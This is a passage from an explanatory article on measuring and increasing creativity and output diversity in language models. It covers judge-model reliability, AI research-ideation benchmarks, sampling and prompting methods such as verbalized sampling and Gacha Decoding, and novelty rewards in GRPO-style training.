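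Judge models did little better. Even with the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists, none of the three models tested had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' ratings on any question, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, whereas scientists rated weak ideas harshly. A prompt encouraging extreme scores barely widened the range. The judges also favoured machine-made ideas. On a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. A creativity programme that relies on such a judge could report that it has overtaken human experts when the experts would disagree.

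The scientists were biased too. In a statistical model of their willingness to pursue a hypothesis, its probability of being true had a weight of 0.31, against 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found a similar preference for the familiar among people who rate chatbot answers. Scientists have better reasons for it, since a failed experiment can waste months. But rewarding a model for ideas that experts would pursue could have the same effect on training, because it would mostly favour safe ideas.

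It is possible to train a better judge. Bao and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs in which one scientist had preferred one hypothesis to another, and trained a reward model on them. The method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each hypothesis i a score sᵢ and assumes that

probability of preferring i to j = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

Training adjusts the scores until the preferences people expressed become likely. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring hypothesis, and equal scores correspond to 50%. On new pairs from biology, the trained model picked the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time, compared with 49% for the best general-purpose reward model. Across novelty, feasibility and probability, the gain over the strongest existing evaluators was up to 27% and averaged 14 percentage points. Independent reviewers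 at academic conferences agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time, so there may be little room to improve on 69%, though the reviewers were judging different material.

### How far to trust a judge model

Those judge models are now dated, and newer ones seem to do better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty and soundness. The correlation between GPT-6 Astra's scores and the experts' was 0.59, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. Weaker judges agreed less with the experts, with a correlation as low as 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. But GPT-6 Astra had generated all 72 ideas, so this test could not have detected the preference for machine-made ideas that Bao and colleagues found.

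Other results are mixed. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) tested whether judge models could tell the best-rated quarter of its ideas from the worst-rated quarter. The most accurate model was right 53.3% of the time, and human reviewers were only slightly more consistent with one another, at 56.1%. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 and human annotators agreed on which of two proposals was more original in 43 of 60 comparisons. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The experts who labelled the pairs had discussed their disagreements, and the benchmark kept only their strong preferences. A human researcher would agree with those labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

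Experts' standards can also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated AI-generated ideas in two rounds, with one human-written idea repeated as a control, and their judgements shifted between the rounds. An operator who compares this month's expert ratings with last year's should therefore include some of last year's outputs in the new batch. Collecting a sample of expert ratings in the programme's own field is also the only good way to learn whether its judge model can be trusted there.

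### Ideas that look better before anyone tries them

The 2024 experiment, which involved more than 100 researchers in language processing, became well known for finding that reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than those of human experts, though slightly less feasible. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *IdeaTaste* that the AI ideas lost part of their advantage when the same team later had ideas carried out. Reviewers can rate a proposal as highly novel before anyone has tried it and found out why it doesn't work.

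Zhong and colleagues gave six models the literature of four fields of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with papers published in those fields in 2026. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but rarely used the same methods. Eleven experienced reviewers then assessed 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored only 4 points lower than the papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success.

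Half of those proposals shared an idea with a 2026 paper. A novelty score that used the 2026 papers as its reference set would favour the other half, but reviewers expected those proposals to do worse. They trailed comparable papers by 26 points on expected success, while the proposals that shared an idea with a paper trailed by 15. The proposals furthest from human work were mostly weaker ideas rather than opportunities that everyone else had missed.

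There are reasons to discount this a little. Researchers seldom publish projects that failed, which gives any set of papers an advantage in expected success. The reviewers also labelled the AI proposals as machine-written in 86% of their reviews, so the blinding only partly worked. Finally, the reviewers were only predicting success, and nobody ran the experiments.

### New settings or new numbers

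In automated research, a computer can run the experiment immediately. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a task by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tries to improve a program that trains a small language model. The agent proposes a change, the program runs, and the change stays only if the result is better. Six models each proposed 100 changes.

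The researchers used the share of changes that were kept as their measure of value. They measured novelty by comparing each proposal with the agent's earlier ones, first by the exact change and then by which variables it changed. Suppose an agent sets the learning rate (the size of each training step) to 0.02, then to 0.03, and then changes the batch size. All three exact changes are new, so exact-match novelty is 1. Only the first and third proposals change a new variable, so variable-level novelty is 0.67. A new combination of variables also counts as new at this level.

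| Model | Value | Exact-match novelty | Variable-level novelty | Kept to the previous variables | Went back to earlier variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 21 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 9 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 24 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 64 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 16 | 36 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 22 | 36 |

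The last two columns count proposals out of 100. The gap between the two kinds of novelty comes from proposals that only gave new values to variables, or combinations of variables, that the agent had already changed. GPT-5.5 almost never repeated a proposal exactly, but 74 of its 96 new proposals were of this kind, and at one point it changed the same variables for 13 proposals in a row. An operator who saw only the score of 0.96 would think the agent was exploring widely.

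Introducing new variables seems to have helped. Proposals with new variables made up 37% of the total and produced 62.8% of the improvement. Models with higher variable-level novelty also tended to end up with better programs (a correlation of 0.79), but with only six models this could be chance. Timing may also explain some of the apparent benefit, because agents introduce more new variables early in a run, when improvements are easiest to find.

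Zhao and colleagues also tried to measure historical novelty. They counted a proposal as new unless the model's written reasoning attributed it to a specific outside source, and 85% to 94% of proposals met this standard. But a model can reuse a published trick without mentioning where it came from, so the figure mostly measures how rarely models cite their sources.

### Beating the experts without inventing anything

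In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) searched the literature instead. Their benchmark has eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming for everyone, including the 24 human experts who attempted the same problems. The main measure is the computing time the experiments need. If the best expert's experiments take 40 hours to reach a score and the model's take 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

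To check whether the submissions contained new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access compare 540 final submissions from 18 models with published work. It could put each submission in one of four categories: a known recipe, a new combination of published parts, a structural change to a published part, or an invention with at least one part that exists nowhere in the literature. It found no inventions among the submissions or among about 1,600 other experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either; 20% were known recipes, 72% were new combinations and 8% changed a published part.

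Opus 5.5 therefore outperformed the experts at work that mostly consists of choosing and combining known methods well, which is at best what Boden calls combinational creativity. The model and the experts may have had little need to invent anything, because the problems came with a fast and reliable score to optimise. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multiplier of Opus 5.0, an older model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The benchmark also supplies the problems, so it doesn't test whether a model can find one worth solving.

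In *Import AI 476*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) treats both TasteVal and AI's recent mathematical breakthroughs as signs that AI systems are gaining the creativity they would need to improve themselves, but the breakthroughs are much stronger evidence of this than TasteVal.

### Discoveries and stock answers

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is historically creative on the standard definition, and it raises almost none of the usual difficulties in judging creativity. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so no embedding model is needed to establish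 that this one is new. Software can check every step, which removes the need for a judge model to assess whether it is right.

The model's share of the credit is less clear. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The result is evidence about what a mathematician and a model can do together, but it doesn't show that the model would have chosen the problem or the approach alone.

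Models can take part in work like this and still compare time to a river, partly because a discovery has to happen only once, whereas tests of everyday prompts measure the most common answers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a fruitful approach each time it tries. Someone who asks once will almost certainly see a conventional attempt. In 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and mathematicians can use a proof checker to discard the rest. Mode collapse makes rare answers rarer, so more attempts are needed, but a search can succeed as long as the chance is not zero.

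Diversity also doesn't matter when the goal is a proof. If a model found the same proof of the Riemann hypothesis every time anyone asked, its answers would have no diversity, but the proof would still be a discovery. A user who asks for ten short stories, however, wants ten different ones, so ten identical stories would be a failure.

The task also pushes a model away from its habits. The obvious approaches to a famous open problem have already failed, so a model that repeats one won't get a proof. But a river is a good metaphor for time, and an ordinary request gives a model no reason to avoid it. In *AlienBench*, one added instruction was enough to change that. For stories and jokes, an operator could have a judge model reject the usual answers as a proof checker rejects faulty steps, but the judges that Bao and colleagues tested rejected almost nothing.

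## Getting more varied output without retraining

The cheapest way to get more variety is to change a sampling setting, and the next cheapest is to reword the request.

### Temperature and cut-offs

Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and only three tokens can come next: "river" with probability 0.85, "thief" with 0.12 and "of", which makes no sense there, with 0.03. To apply a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

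new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At temperature 2, the probability of "river" falls to 0.64. "Thief", the good alternative, doubles to 0.24, but "of", which is nonsense here, quadruples to 0.12.

The software can discard unlikely tokens before it draws one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token that is at least a certain fraction as likely as the top one. In the example at temperature 2, top-k with k = 2 removes "of". So does min-p with a fraction of 0.2, because the threshold is 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.128. Top-p with p = 0.9 removes "of" at temperature 1, where "river" and "thief" add up to 0.97, but keeps it at temperature 2, where they add up to only 0.88. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) gives this as the reason top-p text loses coherence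 at high temperatures.

A real model samples from tens of thousands of tokens, most of which are wrong at any given point. If 10,000 nonsensical tokens shared that 0.03 equally, their combined probability at temperature 2 would be 0.93.

Cut-offs can't fully solve this, because models do not reliably rank good tokens above bad ones. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3.5-35B begin a story with "In". They forced a different next token each time, let the model finish each story with its most probable text, and had a judge model score the results. The top-ranked token, "2045", led to a story that received full marks, as did "Obsidian", ranked 201st, and "cartoons", ranked 42,273rd. But the token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story", and the one ranked 508th put a Chinese word into an English sentence, so any cut-off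 that excludes these errors also excludes "cartoons".

To measure how much variety this loses, Banayeeanzade and colleagues restricted the first two tokens to ones that had passed the judge's test, then sampled normally. The mean pairwise distance between outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p, each at its best settings among those that kept at least 80% of outputs valid. The scores varied a lot within each method, and running a judge on every token would be impractical, but the result suggests that ordinary sampling misses good options.

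A model may rank tokens correctly and still not give answers that are both valid and varied. When asked for a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the valid tokens first, so a cut-off just after the last valid token could give valid, evenly spread answers. The usual cut-offs missed that point because the number of valid tokens changes from one step to the next.

These losses compound over a long text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which the valid tokens rank as the most likely and each token's probability is a constant fraction of the one ranked above it. They measure diversity as the effective number of valid answers divided by the actual number. As the share of valid outputs approaches 100%, the maximum diversity falls by at least half at every point where the model has a choice. Ten such points would leave at most about a thousandth of the possible variety.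 Real models are less regular, so the exact rate doesn't apply to them.

In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled whole answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, at extreme temperatures. They discarded every answer whose quality was below 95% of the model's ordinary average for that prompt, then computed the Vendi score of the rest. Going from ordinary sampling to temperature 3 with k = 10 raised the score for chat answers from 2.41 to 3.28 but lowered it for stories from 5.25 to 3.07. At temperature 5 with k = 20, the score for stories was 0.03, because almost no stories passed the quality test. Stories have many more tokens than chat answers, so sampling has more chances to go wrong.

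Users can't always change the temperature. Geng and colleagues could not change it for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 with thinking mode on. One possible substitute is to change the language a model reasons in. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning in a mix of languages at temperature 1 gave about as much diversity as reasoning in English at temperature 2.

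### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues used a method called verbalized sampling to get their stories about Patagonia and the last star. It works as follows:

1. The operator asks for several answers at once, usually five, and tells the model to write an estimated probability next to each.
2. A program reads the list and draws one answer at random, or keeps them all.
3. For more variety, the operator sets a ceiling, for example by asking only for answers with a probability below 0.1.

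For the coffee jokes, the model gave five different puns with probabilities of 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.07. These add up to 0.62, so a program that picks jokes in proportion to their probabilities would pick the first 29% of the time and the last 11%. Picking all five equally often would give more variety. Zhang and colleagues kept every answer in their creative writing tests.

The method works because a collapsed model asked for a joke about coffee tells the most likely one every time, whereas the most likely list of five jokes contains five different ones. The model writes the probabilities as text, and they are not the numbers that the sampling software uses, but they carry some information. The probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 assigned to the US states were closer to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text than equal probabilities would have been.

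The table gives diversity scores averaged across the models tested. Each score is the mean pairwise cosine distance as a percentage. For the follow-up requests, the researchers kept asking for another answer in the same conversation.

| Task | Direct request | Follow-up requests | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
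| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.6 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

People also rated the outputs as more varied. For each task, 30 people rated pairs of outputs from the same method on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Compared with a direct request, verbalized sampling raised the average rating from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. Plain lists, which leave out the probabilities, scored 2.07, 2.76 and 2.93. By these ratings, a plain list gives most of the benefit for jokes but almost none for stories.

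Verbalized sampling lowered quality slightly on average. On a judge model's 100-point scale, scores fell from 61.9 to 61.0 for poems, from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and from 84.0 to 82.8 for jokes. The changes varied much more between individual models. GPT-4.1's poems lost 4.9 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gained 9.1, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the judge. A variant in which the model reasons step by step before it writes the list scored higher on poems than the standard method, with 25.8 for diversity and 64.7 for quality. In the researchers' own safety test, verbalized sampling hardly changed how often models refused harmful requests.

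Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models benefit more, but the trend is clear only for poems with the reasoning variant. There, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained an average of 15.4 points of diversity, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 6.8. With the standard method, the larger models gained an average of 9.6 points on poems and the smaller ones 6.4, but nearly all of that difference comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained 14.8. GPT-4.1 gained 4.6, less than GPT-4.1-mini. The larger models also lost less quality on poems. On stories and jokes, the larger model in each pair gained slightly less diversity than the smaller one.

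Lowering the probability ceiling generally increased diversity in poems, stories and jokes, even with ceilings as low as 0.001. It worked less well when the number of correct answers was limited, as with US states. In that case, the models found the largest share of the correct answers at a ceiling of around 0.1, accuracy fell as the ceiling was lowered, and ceilings below 0.01 often produced empty replies.

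Verbalized sampling also works well in combination with other methods. Zhang and colleagues tried six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adjusting the temperature further improved the balance between diversity and quality, and verbalized sampling still did better than direct requests and requests for lists. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method for operators with access to a model's parameters, who can put some of the base model's original layers back into the finished assistant without new training. On questions with many correct answers, combining this method with verbalized sampling produced more diversity than verbalized sampling alone.

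### Do the probabilities matter?

An operator can leave out the probabilities if a plain list gives nearly the same variety. Zhang and colleagues found the probabilities worthwhile on average, but two of their nine models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, wrote slightly more varied poems with a plain list. In a larger comparison with newer models, Geng and colleagues found that the plain list gave more variety for chat. These are their results for Claude Opus 4.8, with 256 answers per prompt and variety measured as the Vendi score of the answers that passed the quality test.

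| Method | Chat: variety | Chat: passed | Stories: variety | Stories: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.84 | 95% | 5.53 | 80% |
| Random string in the request | 2.89 | 98% | 6.14 | 97% |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.10 | 95% | 6.91 | 47% |
| Random persona | 5.54 | 94% | 8.37 | 84% |
| Plain list | 7.87 | 89% | 5.65 | 19% |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 80% | 11.84 | 98% |

Plain lists did better than verbalized sampling on chat but worse on stories, for all four models for which Geng and colleagues give full results. Geng and colleagues suggest that lists did better than in earlier work because they tuned the number of answers per list and collected far more answers. This approach lowered the quality of the stories. Before the quality test, Opus 4.8's listed stories were more varied than those from verbalized sampling (9.67 against 8.31), but four out of five of the listed stories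 failed the test. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that asking for more answers per request increased diversity and reduced quality.

A model can avoid repeating itself within a list because it can read what it has already written, but a second list starts from nothing and may contain the same answers. When Geng and colleagues removed the randomness between lists by always taking the most probable token, GPT-OSS-120B's score for listed chat answers fell from 7.62 to 4.71. Follow-up requests in one conversation avoid this problem, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests they did not reduce quality on average. But they need a separate call for every answer, and the model has to process a longer conversation each time.

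Asking for something unusual requires nothing extra, but it raises deviation more reliably than diversity, as the durian answers in Parikh's census show. Setting a low probability ceiling in verbalized sampling also requests unusual answers, but the model writes several at once, which discourages it from writing durian five times.

### Letting dice make the choices

The most varied method in the table takes the random choices away from the model. For a story, Gacha Decoding works like this:

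1. The model names four decisions that will shape the story, such as its setting or narrator.
2. For the first decision, it lists at least 32 options, and an ordinary random number generator picks one.
3. The model lists options for the next decision in light of the earlier picks, and the process repeats. A story set in ancient Rome, for example, can lead to options about gladiators that a general list would never have included.
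4. The model proposes eight complete ideas that fit all the picks, and the generator chooses one.
5. In a fresh conversation, the model writes the story.

The external generator is essential. When Geng and colleagues had Opus 4.8 choose "at random" from its own lists instead, variety in chat fell by about half, from 10.61 to 5.34, because the model favoured options near the middle. Models also struggle with other random choices. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 keeps answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

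Gacha Decoding produced kinds of story that the other methods missed. For a prompt about a haunted flat in Singapore, it was the only method to produce stories in the second person, though every method had 256 attempts. The story comparison may overstate its advantage a little, because the instructions listed the same features that the diversity score measured. The other prompting methods got that list too, but Gacha Decoding is built to vary one feature at a time and could make more use of it. On chat, one in five of its answers was invalid, so without a quality filter, users would receive many more bad answers than with a direct request.

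### Choosing a method

Asking the model for a plain list is the best place to start for jokes, titles, product names and other short items. One call produces many answers, and weak ones are easy to discard. If one list does not provide enough, the operator can include the earlier answers in the next request and ask the model to avoid them.

A model that has to fit five stories into one reply tends to write worse ones, so long pieces need a different approach. Using a random persona takes only one call per story and, in Geng and colleagues' test, gave more variety than verbalized sampling with a much smaller loss of quality. Gacha Decoding takes seven calls per story, several of which produce long lists of intermediate options. The extra calls are justified when a few outputs have to be both good and very different. Gacha Decoding also lets the operator choose what varies, whereas a higher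 temperature may change only the wording.

Verbalized sampling works well when the likelihood of each answer matters, as in simulating how a population would answer a survey, because the program can draw common answers more often than rare ones. It is less economical when each user sees only one answer, because the operator pays to generate five and discards four.

Switching models may increase variety as much as changing the prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked 18 open models for as many answers as possible to real user requests. They scored each model by adding up the quality of its distinct answers and dividing by the highest total possible. The best single model scored 23.8%, while choosing the best model for each request would have scored 33.0%. A selector trained to predict the best model for each request scored 26.3%. An operator with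 only a few recurring kinds of request can instead test several models on each kind and keep the one that does best.

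## Rewarding novelty in training

An operator has to apply a prompting method to every request and pay for the longer prompt or extra calls each time. Training can make variety the model's default. This requires a reward that is higher for new answers, and training will raise that reward in whatever way is easiest, including ways the designers did not intend.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

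Many novelty rewards plug into group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each training prompt, it works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The software turns each reward into an advantage, which compares the answer with its siblings, the other answers in the group.
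4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with positive advantages become more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable.

If answer i has reward rᵢ, then

advantage of i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

GRPO also limits the size of each step. Changing an answer's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, brings no further gain, and training usually penalizes drift from the original model. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

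Training of this kind can narrow a model's answers even when the reward neither favours nor penalises variety. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) used problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two neighbours match. A checker gave every correct solution the same reward. But a solution that appears in five of eight answers is reinforced five times, while one that appears once is reinforced once, so whichever was slightly more common at the start comes to dominate. Before training, the small model Qwen2.5-3B could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, the number fell to as few as 22. Large commercial models also concentrate on a few solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in all 1,024 of its answers to a set of colouring problems,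 yet eight attempts at the same problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings.

### Combining quality and diversity

The obvious remedy is to add diversity to the reward, but the result depends on how designers combine it with quality. In an invented group of four answers, A is good but ordinary, B is good and unusual, C is novel nonsense, and D is dull and weak. The table gives each answer's quality, diversity and advantage under three possible rewards.

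| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Quality alone | Quality × diversity | Quality + diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.09 | −0.24 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 1.69 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.41 | −0.82 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.47 | −0.63 | −1.4 |

The four multiplied rewards are 0.18, 0.48, 0.09 and 0.12. Their mean is 0.2175 and their standard deviation is 0.155, so B's advantage is (0.48 − 0.2175) / 0.155, or 1.69.

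Multiplying ranks the nonsense, C, last, while adding ranks it above D, the dull weak answer. Both rewards give C a negative advantage, but only because A and B are in the group. If the model had written only C and D, the added reward would have given C an advantage of 1 and D an advantage of −1, and training would have made the nonsense more likely. The multiplied reward would have done the reverse. But with the multiplied reward, training also makes A, the best answer in the group, less likely, which is a poor tradeoff when users read only one answer.

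Albalak and colleagues built a multiplied reward of this kind, Diversified GRPO (DGRPO), by adapting an earlier method for preference training. An answer's diversity is its mean cosine distance from its siblings. Its quality is a reward model's score s, passed through an S-shaped function:

quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + 5))).

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, proposed DARLING, a method that counts differences in meaning instead of measuring distances. A classifier sorts the answers to a prompt into clusters of equivalent answers, and each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that fall outside its cluster. In the paper's example, two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes and scores 2/3, while the remaining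 two jokes score 1. The reward is the diversity score multiplied by the reward model's score.

DARLING also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. If a reward model scores four answers 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the differences may be pure noise. Yet the division turns them into advantages of 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41, as large as those in a group where one answer is really better. Removing this step raised the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench from 3.35 to 5.49, which makes it as important to the result as the diversity reward. Removing it made no difference to ordinary GRPO in mathematics, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong and adds no noise.

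The main results for two Llama models are below. The win rate is how often a judge model rated the Llama model's answer above GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length.

| Model and training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO for quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, before | 44.6% | 2.95 |
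| Llama-3.3-70B, GRPO for quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING mostly kept the smaller model from losing variety, since 5.49 is hardly more than the 5.28 it started with. The larger model gained variety. However, the classifiers used in training and in the test learned from the same human labels, so they may share mistakes that the trained models could exploit.

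Li and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards after putting them on the same scale. The smaller model then gave 5.23 distinct answers and won 53.2% of comparisons, close to the results for multiplication. A well-trained chatbot probably writes too little outright nonsense for the choice between adding and multiplying to matter much at the start of training. It could matter more later, if training has begun to push the model towards strange answers.

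### Rewarding variety among correct answers

A checker that knows right from wrong allows a stricter rule. In *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), only correct answers can earn a novelty bonus:

bonus = 1 − (cosine similarity to the most similar earlier or sibling answer), or 0 if the answer is wrong

final advantage = ordinary GRPO advantage + γ × bonus, where γ sets the strength of the bonus.

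Suppose a model solves an easy problem in all six attempts. Under ordinary GRPO, it learns nothing from them because every advantage is zero. With the bonus, a near copy whose similarity to another solution is 0.95 gets 0.05γ, and a solution that takes a different route and has a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.6γ. Hu and colleagues add the bonus after dividing by the standard deviation, so that its effect doesn't depend on how much the other rewards in the group vary.

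Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. With the variety bonus alone, average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 47.1% under GRPO to 51.1%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 70.6%. Rewarding variety therefore improved the model's typical answer as well as its range of answers. A model that tries more approaches in training has more chances to find one that works.

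The bonus can't help with problems that the model never solves. For those, ExTra has the model continue from a promising half-finished solution, the one in which it was least uncertain about its next token. Restarting alone raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered 16-attempt accuracy by 1.2 points, since it returns the model to paths it already favours. The bonus and restarting together reached 52.0% on a single attempt and 73.2% on 16 attempts. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the gains were only 1.0 and 2.6 points.

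Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, give a bonus to wrong answers too. They represent each answer by the average h of the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text, and set

reward = correctness + β × hᵀΣ⁻¹h, with Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over all the answers in the group.

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant and β sets the strength of the bonus. In the simple case where every h has length 1 and any two are either identical or at right angles, an answer that shares its direction with m − 1 others has hᵀΣ⁻¹h = 1/(λ + m). A unique answer therefore gets nearly 1, and each of four copies gets about a quarter. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way solved as many problems in 80 attempts as its GRPO-trained counterpart did in 256. A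 bonus for new mistakes gives the model some direction when every attempt fails. In a task without a reliable checker, however, it would carry the same risk as adding quality and diversity.

Mathematics also allows a method without a novelty reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of every correct solution that the model finds and keep training on all of them equally, however often each one turned up. Adding this to existing training methods raised both accuracy and variety at three model sizes, and it beat eight other training methods on both measures across five kinds of problem. The method needs a checker that can detect when two correct solutions are really different, which is possible for colourings but hardly for poems.

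### Learning from raters and from base models

Preference training can reward novelty in writing without relying on an automatic score to identify good work, because the designers can choose which pairs of answers the model learns from. Diverse Preference Optimization, for example, prefers the most diverse of the good answers and rejects the least diverse. When Li and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave 4.34 distinct answers, more than with GRPO for quality but fewer than before training.

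Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, let people choose the better answer and use novelty only to decide how much each choice counts. They collected more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity, along with raters' scores, and made 42,058 English pairs in which raters had found one response more creative. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, training lowers

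loss = −w × log σ(β log [p(a) / p₀(a)] − β log [p(b) / p₀(b)]).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, p is the probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the probability before preference training began. Lowering the loss raises the probability of a relative to that of b. Without w, this is ordinary direct preference optimisation. The weight w is a sum of up to four scores for the preferred answer: diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. If w includes only the diversity score, a pair whose preferred answer scores 0.9 has three times the weight of one whose preferred answer scores 0.3. The weighting does not reward a novel but nonsensical answer unless the raters preferred it.

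The individual scores only roughly measure the qualities they are named after. Surprise is high for any text to which another language model assigns a low probability. Novelty depends on how far apart in meaning the words within an answer are, compared with other answers to the same prompt. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, an answer whose words are unusually close in meaning also counts as novel. Ismayilzada and colleagues used the same formulas to show that their models had become more novel, diverse and surprising. A blind comparison by human judges is better evidence. Judges most consistently preferred the version weighted for novelty, diversity and surprise to the other models, which included GPT-4o. The version that also weighted quality did slightly worse. The test had only 320 comparisons on four sentence-completion prompts.

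*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) draws on the variety in base models' writing instead of using a novelty score in training. An existing program lets a base model and the assistant made from it write a text together. The base model chooses the next token where that token is uncertain. The assistant chooses the predictable tokens and the punctuation, which keeps the text coherent. Sahu and colleagues generated 12,000 such texts, put markers around the stretches written by the base model, and fine-tuned the assistant on them. The assistant learned to write the markers itself and to write less conventionally between them.

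One study compared stories written by several versions of Llama-3.1-8B, including one trained with Creative Preference Optimization. A judge model rated the stories' coherence and relevance from 1 to 5, and a reward model based on human preferences rated the writing from 1 to 10.

| Version | Vendi score | Coherence | Relevance | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 2.91 | 3.69 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
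| Creative Preference Optimization | 3.85 | 3.45 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| Same texts without the markers | 3.98 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 5.85 |
| CreativeInstruct | 4.75 | 3.55 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

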